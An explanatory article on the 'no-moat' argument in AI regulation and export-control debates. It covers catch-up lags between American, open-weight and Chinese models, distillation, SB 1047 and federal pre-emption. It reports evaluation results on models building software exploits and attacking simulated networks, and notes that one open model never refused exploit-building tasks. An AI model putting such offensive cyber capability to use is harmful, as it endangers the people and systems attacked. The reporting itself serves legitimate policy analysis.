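# The no-moat argument in debates on AI regulation and export controls

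## What is the no-moat argument, and why does it matter for policy?

The no-moat argument is the claim that no AI developer or country can keep a lasting lead, because others soon match its models. Since 2023, its proponents have concluded from this that rules that hold back the leading developers, or keep their technology from foreign rivals, achieve little and have serious drawbacks. Some critics dispute the facts, while others accept them but draw the opposite conclusion. The dispute bears on whether the United States should regulate the companies that build the most capable systems, restrict the publication of such systems, limit sales of AI chips to China, or keep Chinese models out of its own market.

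### Origin

The investor Warren Buffett popularized the term "economic moat" for whatever protects a company from its competitors. Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, used the word in a memo he circulated there in early April 2023 (Fortune, 2023). Patel and Ahmad (2023), of the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, published the leaked text on 4 May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, but said they disagreed with it. Google confirmed the memo was authentic but called it one person's opinion, according to Futurism.

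Sernau was worried about competition from hobbyists and academics working with LLaMA, a Meta language model that had leaked to the public in March 2023. Within about a month, a programmer had it running, slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, and a group from several universities had turned it into a chatbot named Vicuna for about $300. A Berkeley team spent $100 on another chatbot, Koala, and found that more than half the time users either preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference. Sernau inferred that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. He also thought a company's control over how people use its models "is a fiction", since anyone whose purpose the company doesn't allow can use a free model instead.

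Sernau's evidence did not fully support his conclusions. Vicuna's supposed parity with Google's chatbot rested on an evaluation that Sernau himself called suspect. Most of the projects started from a model that Meta had already paid to train, so they mainly showed that adapting an existing model is cheap. In June 2023, the venture capitalist Shahin Farshchi told Congress that training the largest language models cost over $100 million and depended on computing resources from Microsoft, Google and Amazon (*Written Testimony*, 2023). Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #11* (2023) that Vicuna at first topped a public ranking of open models but lost that place as soon as the organisers added closed ones.

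The memo reached policy debates within weeks. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license "powerful" models. A week later the technology blog Techdirt cited the memo against him in *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat*, which described the licence as a way to get from Congress the protection that OpenAI's technology did not provide. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a fuller case the same year in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, which contains nearly every step of the argument people still make.

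A version of the argument about countries appeared in Congress at about the same time. At a House Science Committee hearing on 22 June 2023, Chairman Frank Lucas warned that America's lead in AI research was narrowing and asked for safeguards "without overregulation" (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). He cited a Stanford study, which found that nine of the ten universities with the most AI papers were Chinese and that Chinese papers received nearly as many citations as American ones. These findings are about research and leave open how close Chinese *models* were to American ones.

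### Weights, compute and licences

A language model consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. A developer sets the weights through training, in which the model predicts pieces of text from a very large collection and software adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Training and inference both take computing power, or compute, which engineers count in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips.

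Falcon, one of the most capable open models of mid-2023, took 60 days to train on 384 Nvidia A100 chips. Narayanan and Kapoor put the cost below $1 million. At the cloud prices they quote, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour, training would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. Their estimate therefore assumes a price near the bottom of the range, though they add that bulk buyers usually pay less. Running a small model can take very little computing power. One of Sernau's examples was a phone producing five tokens, or word fragments, a second.

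A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Just Security, an online journal on law and security policy, explains that an adversary with the weights can run the model without restrictions, alter it for harmful purposes or study it to build a competitor. Keeping the weights secret offers only partial protection, because a user abroad may get what they want from the model's answers alone. A rival can also train its own model on those answers, a technique called distillation. Vicuna's developers used a simple form of it, training their model on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

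In this debate, a frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available at the time. The catch-up lag is how long a follower's model takes to gain a capability after it first appears in a leading model.

An export licence is a government's permission to send an item to a specific buyer or destination. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants or refuses licences for "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technology with both commercial and military applications. Its authority comes from a 2018 act, according to American Action Forum, a Washington think tank. The traditional purpose of export controls is to keep adversaries from acquiring technology that would strengthen their armed forces, but governments now also use them as a general economic weapon and bargain over them in trade talks, according to CSIS's *Reining in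 the Export Control Arms Race*.

The chip controls at the centre of this debate date from October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The controls applied to every buyer in China, including those with harmless commercial uses, and covered chips made outside the United States with American technology. CNAS's *The Cloud Can Solve America's AI Problems* (2023) criticised them for that breadth.

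### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the policy argument runs as follows.

1. Know-how spreads. (Empirical.)
2. Followers match the leading models within months. (Empirical.)
3. So a restriction, on developers at home or on exports, denies rivals little. (Empirical, apart from the word "little".)
4. The restriction still costs those who obey it. (Empirical.)
5. So the government should not impose it. (A value judgement.)

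Know-how was visibly spreading in 2023. Sernau wrote that Google's researchers were regularly leaving for other companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to several organisations that had published their entire code and training method.

The pace in step 2 has to be measured, because it does not follow from falling costs alone. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 44-fold drop between 2012 and 2019 in the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed level of performance, which means the cost halved roughly every fifteen months. At that rate, a $100 million training run would still cost over $2 million seven years later. A follower who keeps up within months must therefore be spending on a comparable scale, finding efficiencies much faster than that, or borrowing from the leader.

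The borrowing matters for step 3, which is probably the weakest step in the argument. If followers catch up quickly under a loose restriction, or none, that is poor evidence that they would do so under a tight one. The projects that impressed Sernau moved quickly because Meta's weights had leaked, and better security at Meta might have slowed them considerably. To get from step 2 to step 3, a proponent has to show that followers would keep pace without what the government proposes to withhold.

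People can also disagree about what counts as "little". Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that licensing might "buy a few years of time" at most, and they counted this against it. Someone who expects governments and companies to use those years to build defences could accept the same estimate and still think licensing well worthwhile.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that licensing would leave a handful of companies in charge of the most advanced models, and that thousands of applications built on one model would share its security flaws. Quoted in R Street Institute's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, Adam Thierer of that think tank objected that enforcement would bring "Orwellian" surveillance of anyone training a model, and he doubted that China would follow the same rules. The American Enterprise Institute similarly argues that export restrictions send foreign customers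 to other suppliers, who then stay in the market, though it allows that the restrictions can work for a while.

Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who had led machine-learning ethics work at Twitter, rejected step 4 at the June 2023 hearing. In *Submitted Written Testimony* (Chowdhury, 2023), she cited the memo and the worry about American competitiveness. She argued from experience, without figures, that good governance had made the products she worked on more innovative, much as brakes let a driver go faster.

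Steps 3 and 4 can look inconsistent, because a licence that nobody can enforce seems unlikely to stifle competition. Proponents can coherently answer that the rule binds law-abiding companies at home but misses foreign and covert developers. The argument then works only to the extent that the dangerous or competing developers are among those the rule misses.

Someone can accept the first four steps and still reject the fifth. The sole purpose of an export control is to deny rivals a capability, but a domestic safety rule usually has other purposes and may exist to stop a company's own product from hurting people. Several opponents of licensing wanted other rules. Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) favoured regulating high-risk applications, as the European Union's draft AI Act proposed. Brookings called licensing impractical and anti-competitive, and in the same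 piece asked for binding standards and a dedicated regulator.

### Three claims under one phrase

People use "no moat" for three different claims: that a company cannot keep its customers, that a country cannot keep its lead, and that nobody can contain a dangerous capability. In his memo, Sernau moves from the first claim to the third without noting the change.

Suppose an American company builds a model that can plan the synthesis of a nerve agent, keeps the weights on its own servers, and blocks requests for such plans.

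- A second American company builds an equal model with the same safeguards and sells it at half the price. The customers leave. The country's lead is intact, and so is the containment.
- Alternatively, the company that catches up is Chinese and guards its model just as closely. The American company's customers stay, because they have built their software around its product. The national lead has gone, but the public still cannot get at the dangerous capability.
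- Or nobody matches the model at all, but a smaller American developer publishes the weights of a weaker one that happens to be good enough at chemistry. The first company keeps its customers and the United States keeps its lead, and anyone can now plan the synthesis.

The last case shows why evidence that a leader can stay ahead is not enough to show that containment will work. A leader may stay well ahead by continuing to improve while followers still reach the fixed level of capability that containment is meant to keep from them.

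Some observers separated the claims early. Hazy Research (2023), a Stanford laboratory whose software had helped the open projects, wrote the day after the leak that big companies' technical moats were eroding but their advantages in business and resources "aren't going anywhere". Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expected that, even as models spread, a few large companies would profit greatly by building them into popular products, selling access or selling chips. So a company's high revenue does not refute the claim about containment, nor would a collapse in prices prove it.

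### Four policies, and two directions

People use the no-moat argument against four kinds of policy. One is rules for frontier developers, such as licences, safety tests and reporting duties. California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, is a well-known attempt to set such rules.

The no-moat argument also matters for limits on the release or export of model weights. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* predicts that open models would get past export controls through theft and intermediaries, and that the controls would destroy the openness that makes such models useful. It proposes judging each model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible, and reserving the riskiest models for vetted researchers.

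Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives two reasons against chip export controls. Smugglers reportedly move chips to China through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, though more inspectors might reduce this. Developers also get more out of each chip through better algorithms, which customs enforcement cannot stop.

The fourth policy is a ban on Chinese models inside the United States. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would have prohibited importing AI models from China or exporting them there. The no-moat objection to an import ban is different because the ban withholds a product from Americans. The closer Chinese models come to matching American ones, the more American users lose by going without them.

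The same premise has also been used to argue for restriction. Zvi was not persuaded by Sernau's memo, but wrote that if its author was right, "we live in a highly doomed world", since no one could then keep dangerous systems out of careless or hostile hands. He saw this as a reason to stop publishing weights. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argues from national rivalry instead. It says that some leakage of technology made little difference when the United States had no close competitor, but that each leak can matter a great deal with an able one just behind. AEI also sees a close race, but concludes that Washington should export more. CSIS's argument is stronger when the follower lacks the leaked item and cannot soon make or buy a substitute, and AEI's is stronger when another supplier is ready to sell one.

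## How quickly do open and Chinese models catch up?

Most estimates from 2025 and 2026 put the best open-weight and Chinese models three to eight months behind the leading American ones. Step 2 of the policy argument, that followers match the leading models within months, was therefore roughly right for those years. The figure depends on what the evaluator tests and how they calculate the lag. A short lag also does not prove that a follower would keep up without the leader's help.

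### Measuring a lag

To measure a catch-up lag, an evaluator tests the follower's model, finds the date when a leading model first scored at least as well, and counts the months from that date to the follower's release. Suppose leading models come out in January, May and September, and a follower's model comes out in November. The evaluator gives all four models a public test and a secret one.

| Test | January leader | May leader | September leader | November follower | Lag |
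|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 70% | 80% | 90% | 80% | 6 months |
| Secret | 30% | 50% | 70% | 30% | 10 months |

In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran a different set of tests and found V4 Pro closest to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests beforehand, so it did not pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly.

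CAISI combined the tests using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

Software finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures. On the scale CAISI uses, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving any task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999, and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260. So on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

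Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measures the lag differently. It combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index, takes the best open-weight model on each day, and finds the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months for January to May 2026. This standard is lenient, because an open model only has to come out ahead in at least 5% of cases when Epoch repeatedly recalculates the index from resampled test scores. If Epoch instead required the open model to have a higher central estimate, the lag would be six months.

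On Epoch's index, for example, the open-weight Chinese model GLM-5.1, released in April 2026, scores 149.94, while GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.00. If GLM-5.1 has to beat GPT-5 to count as having caught up, it is eight months behind. If the 0.06-point difference is treated as noise, GLM-5.1 is less than five months behind, because no leading model was much better than GPT-5 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November.

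Epoch also reports an average gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The matching rule may therefore explain a good part of why Epoch estimates a lag of four months and CAISI estimates eight.

### The estimates

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released the open-weight GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and several evaluators estimated how far it lagged behind closed models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), a personal web page by yaroslavvb, gives the shortest estimate, 3.4 months, based on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, the same as GPT-5.4, while the best closed model at the time scored 60.

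CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cyber security, GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cyber security. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. GLM-5.2 again did about as well as Opus 4.6. AISI also tested the models on simulated computer networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps to complete, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this network as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on this result because it has few such networks, and because a model may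 get stuck through poor planning as well as poor hacking.

A month after GLM-5.2, another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3. AISI and CAISI jointly tested its cyber skills and found it better than GLM-5.2 but well below the leading models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In one test, ExploitBench, models try to build attacks on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, whereas the leading models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

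In "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is one in ten, it would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts. A real network might be harder to attack, since the simulated one has no defenders or alarms. The two institutes did not estimate a lag in months from these results, and their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 is uncertain because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

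GLM-5.3 followed later in the summer. Epoch AI reported in October, on its page *Open-weight models*, that GLM-5.3 had the highest score of any open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, matching the leading closed models of six to seven months before.

| Evaluator and date | Follower | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models since January 2023 | General index | 3 months |
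| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | General index | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General index | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall; cyber | About 6; about 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber: short tasks; simulated networks | 4; almost 7 |
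| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Furniture assembly, from photographs | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

Chinese models as a group have lagged further than open-weight ones. Epoch AI found that every model to lead its index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. The two groups only partly overlap, because Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed and American companies such as Meta and OpenAI have published weights. These American releases probably shortened the open-weight lag in the earlier years.

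It is hard to say whether followers are gaining. AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities was six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025, and later fell to four to seven months. Epoch's estimate of the general lag rose from three months to four. The gap in index points rose from 7 to 8, but the 90% confidence interval for the newer figure runs from 7 to 11, so the gap may not have changed. SemiAnalysis, the firm that published Sernau's memo, argues that open models have become more useful. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic's revenue grow. By contrast, they claim that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 of January 2025, which is surely an exaggeration.

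### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on CAISI's three mathematics tests, close to GPT-5.5's 96% to 100%. These tests are public, and so easy for current models that the scores barely distinguish the leading models from those behind them. PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, is harder, and CAISI has never published the tasks. V4 Pro scored 44% on PortBench, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5.

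Z.ai said GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6 and no better than V4 Pro.

Developers can tune a model to a public test, on purpose or by training on text that contains the answers. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do more of this, and warns that its estimates of the lag may be too short as a result. Tuning can't be the whole explanation, because V4 Pro also fell behind on a public set of hacking challenges, scoring an estimated 32% against 46% for Opus 4.6. It may be weaker at some tasks that require many steps in a row.

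Average lags can also mislead people worried about containment, because a follower can be closer in a dangerous skill than it is overall. CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind overall but four months behind in cyber security. GLM-5.3 was months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index, yet Epoch reported in October 2026 that the model could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks when the fixes had been published but not yet sent to users. It did so for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

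Evaluators usually give each model the same number of tokens, so their results don't reflect differences in price. At list prices, one of AISI's longest network runs cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. Someone with a fixed budget could therefore make about seventy attempts with V4 Pro for each attempt with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts would help on tasks where V4 Pro sometimes succeeds, but not on tasks where it always gets stuck at the same step.

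CAISI also measured the American models' capabilities with their outer safeguards switched off. A malicious user of the public versions would run into those safeguards, but CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused in ten exploit-building tasks. The gap in what such a user could obtain is therefore probably smaller than the gap in capability.

Finally, these lags run from one public release to another. A leading developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. If the leader had been using its model for three months before release, and the follower published immediately, a measured lag of six months would really be nine. Followers may hold models back too, which would offset some of this. Zvi, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, says one can argue for a lag of four to seven months, but only by counting from public release and ignoring Anthropic's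 Mythos models. On ExploitBench, CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57% and GLM-5.2 at 21%. (The later joint assessment gave GLM-5.2 a slightly higher 24%.)

### How followers catch up

Chinese developers have kept this close with far less computing power. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. To stay within months of the leader, a company with that much less compute has to get more out of each chip. It can copy methods, build on published weights, hire people who know how the leader works, train on the leader's outputs, or make discoveries of its own.

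Copying an AI system can be fast, partly because the developers who go second know that it can be done. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although public information about it was limited. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several other developers had their own within months. Epoch estimates that training one of these, DeepSeek's R1, took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and guesses, very roughly, that o1 took ten times as many.

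If training takes three months, a follower that learned every detail of a new model on its release day would still be three months late, and the leader would have made further progress by then. In practice, followers do not learn every detail. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, which suggests that they still have to work out a great deal for themselves.

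Published weights let followers build on an existing model, as projects did with LLaMA in 2023. But the leader can study an open model as easily as anyone else. Staff also move in both directions. Researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI in France, but the richest companies also recruit from their rivals and universities. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that the American companies pay about twice as much even after adjusting for the cost of living.

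Followers also make discoveries. DeepSeek's researchers developed MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, and GRPO, a way of training a model by trial and error that takes less computing power. A shortage of chips may encourage such work by giving a company more reason to risk trying methods that need fewer of them. But testing new ideas also takes chips, and some ideas help only at large scale. The Transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models), scaling laws (which predict how models improve with size) and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. Anson Ho of Epoch sees no reason to expect poorer companies to innovate faster, and thinks they are more likely to be slower.

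### Distillation and dependence

Distillation is the one method that clearly favours the follower. In strict distillation, the weaker model learns to reproduce the probabilities that the stronger one assigns to each possible next token. An outside company usually sees only the finished text, so it discards the poor answers and trains its model on the rest. This gives it worked solutions from a model that the leader spent heavily to develop.

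DeepSeek has shown how well this works, using its own R1 as the teacher and several of Alibaba's Qwen models as students. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 73% on AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 80% for R1. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 62%, compared with 72% for R1. A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 29% on AIME and 34% on GPQA-Diamond, so a very small model cannot learn everything from its teacher.

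Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, its family of models, by training on its outputs without permission. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion tokens this way, and about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. Epoch cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks 100 billion could meaningfully improve a model. Zvi assumes that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is also distilled from Claude, though Anthropic did not name Z.ai in the accusation Epoch describes.

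Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so its word alone should not settle the matter. Even if they did take the outputs, it is unclear how much the outputs contributed to their models' ability. Epoch's evidence on that is thin, as Ho admits. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but other improvements contributed to that saving. Ho tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several times over, which is less than the tenfold gap. Even with distillation, a follower still has to do its own large-scale trial-and-error training if its model is to reason well across many kinds of task.

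A company that relies on distillation can stay close to the leader without being able to overtake it. Two companies could both be six months behind, one doing its own research and the other training mainly on the leader's outputs. If the leader stopped improving, both would catch up. The first would then overtake the leader, while the second would have no better model to learn from and would slow to the pace of its own research. Both would have the same lag until the leader stopped, so we can't tell from the estimates above which kind of follower the Chinese companies are.

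Chinese labs are probably somewhere between dependent and independent followers. DeepSeek's inventions and the heavy spending on experiments at MiniMax and Zhipu AI are signs of real research ability. No Chinese model has yet led Epoch's index, which one would expect of either a dependent follower or an independent one with a tenth of the chips.

Models that leaders keep to themselves or release only to selected customers may provide better evidence, because rivals cannot easily distil them. If followers depend heavily on distillation, their lag should grow as leaders restrict access. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever recorded. AISI cautions that its estimated lag of four to seven months does not predict whether open models will make similar jumps, and Kimi K3 had not done so by July. Epoch's October figure for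 GLM-5.3 is at the upper end of AISI's range. This might be an early sign of a growing lag, but the difference is small and the two institutes use different tests.

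## Does fast catch-up make rules for frontier developers pointless?

Fast catch-up limits what rules for frontier developers can achieve, but it does not make them pointless. Critics who disagree make two objections. The futility objection is that a rule achieves nothing, because someone it doesn't bind will soon release an equally dangerous model. The competitive-loss objection is that the rule slows American developers down and lets China take the lead.

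Opponents of California's Senate Bill 1047 argued in 2024 both that rivals catch up too quickly for rules on frontier developers to matter and that regulation would make the United States lose its lead. These objections are hard to reconcile. If no lead can last, the United States will lose its own with or without regulation. Losing to competitors because of regulation is a serious worry only if the lead is real but small enough for a rule to erase.

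### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered versions of those models fine-tuned, or trained further, with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

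Before training a covered model, the developer had to secure it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol that described how it would test for dangers. It had to publish the protocol, with secrets removed, and from 2026 hire an outside auditor every year. The developer did not need the state's permission to train or release a model, but it could not release one that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. It also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision.

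The state's attorney general could sue developers who broke the rules. According to Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, the fine was 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation that led to harm and 30% for later ones.

The bill made some allowance for the futility objection. Harm did not count as critical if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find from sources other than covered models. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took a twenty-fifth of the computing power in the bill's threshold, which would have made R1 too small to be a covered model. So if R1 would readily explain how to do something, an American developer would probably not have been responsible for a model that explained the same thing. The allowance covered only information, so harm from a model that carried out an attack itself would still have counted as critical.

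### The opponents and the veto

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, had invested in nearly 100 AI companies and campaigned against the bill. In a letter to Wiener that August, a16z (2024) wrote that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" and that this was "the worst time" to burden American ones. It cited one newspaper article from the week before as evidence of the catch-up. The firm's campaign website claimed the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), Anjney Midha, a partner at the firm, called the bill "asymmetric warfare against ourselves", arguing that rival countries were not slowing down.

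OpenAI (2024) also opposed the bill but asked for federal rules, which it thought would help the US keep its "competitive advantage against countries like China". Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. He was nearly right, because OpenAI mostly objected to such rules being enforced by a state rather than the federal government.

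Zoe Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, worried more about open models. She expected developers to stop publishing weights if the law held them liable for other people's misuse, and warned of a "pernicious impact on U.S. competitiveness". But by June 2024, two Chinese open models, Qwen 2 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, were already generally stronger than Meta's Llama 3 70B, according to *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024). If the law had stopped Meta from publishing weights, anyone who wanted a strong open model could have used a Chinese one.

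Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it singled out models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not people were using it in a risky setting. He mentioned harm to innovation, but not China, foreign developers or open-weight competitors.

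Newsom's point about small models resembles the futility objection, since he expected danger from models that the bill did not cover. But he wanted a different law rather than no law. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". Opponents may have swayed him in private by talking about China, but his stated reasons give no evidence of that.

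### Pre-emption and the state laws

The dispute then moved to Washington, over whether Congress should pre-empt, or override, state AI laws. Republicans tried to put a ten-year moratorium on such laws into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

In November 2025, President Trump asked Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, either in the annual defence bill or in a separate one. His aim, quoted in Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025), was that "nobody will ever be able to compete with America". When the defence bill proved unsuitable, he signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The White House asked Congress for pre-emption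 again in March 2026. Its AI adviser, David Sacks, said that fifty different sets of rules would "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race", according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

Trump's view is nearly the opposite of the no-moat argument, because he expects the right policy to give the United States a lead that nobody can challenge. Sacks's warning is the competitive-loss objection, but many of the laws he wanted to override have little to do with frontier models. For example, a Texas law requires government agencies and health care providers to disclose when they use AI to deal with people, and that requirement probably wouldn't help a Chinese developer catch up.

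The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that pre-emption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government by 2035. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, and most of the money is extra tax revenue from American businesses adopting AI faster. Even if the estimate is right, those businesses could use models from anywhere.

Three states have enacted laws for frontier developers. Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. It omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement, compulsory audits and ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is similar, and Illinois followed with Senate Bill 315.

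In Congress, even the leading supporters of pre-empting state AI laws came to propose federal duties in exchange. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. It would also have required frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and undergo an independent audit every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July.

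After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan began rewriting the bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico reporting that she may go ahead without Obernolte. If she succeeds, developers would have to meet the federal standard in every state without a stricter law.

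### Would a delay hand China the lead?

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides a specific delay against which to test the competitive-loss objection. Under its voluntary framework, a developer gives the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners (Mondaq, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, 2026). An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and companies had asked for 14. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* cites press reports that Sacks had phoned Trump to warn that the order would hurt the United States in its race with China.

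Suppose the leader is *g* months ahead and a rule delays each of its releases by *d* months. An independent follower keeps to its own schedule, so the gap shrinks to *g* − *d*. A follower who copies has to wait for the leader's release before it can start, so it loses *d* months as well and the gap stays near *g*. Most real followers do some of both. If a share *s* of the delay passes on to the follower, the gap becomes

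*g* − (1 − *s*) × *d*.

The table gives the results for the 30-day window and the abandoned 90-day window, with leads of four and eight months. Those leads are close to the ends of the range that evaluators measured in 2026.

| Lead before the rule | Delay | Independent follower (*s* = 0) | Half-dependent follower (*s* = ½) | Copying follower (*s* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month | 3 months | 3.5 months | 4 months |
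| 8 months | 1 month | 7 months | 7.5 months | 8 months |
| 4 months | 3 months | 1 month | 2.5 months | 4 months |
| 8 months | 3 months | 5 months | 6.5 months | 8 months |

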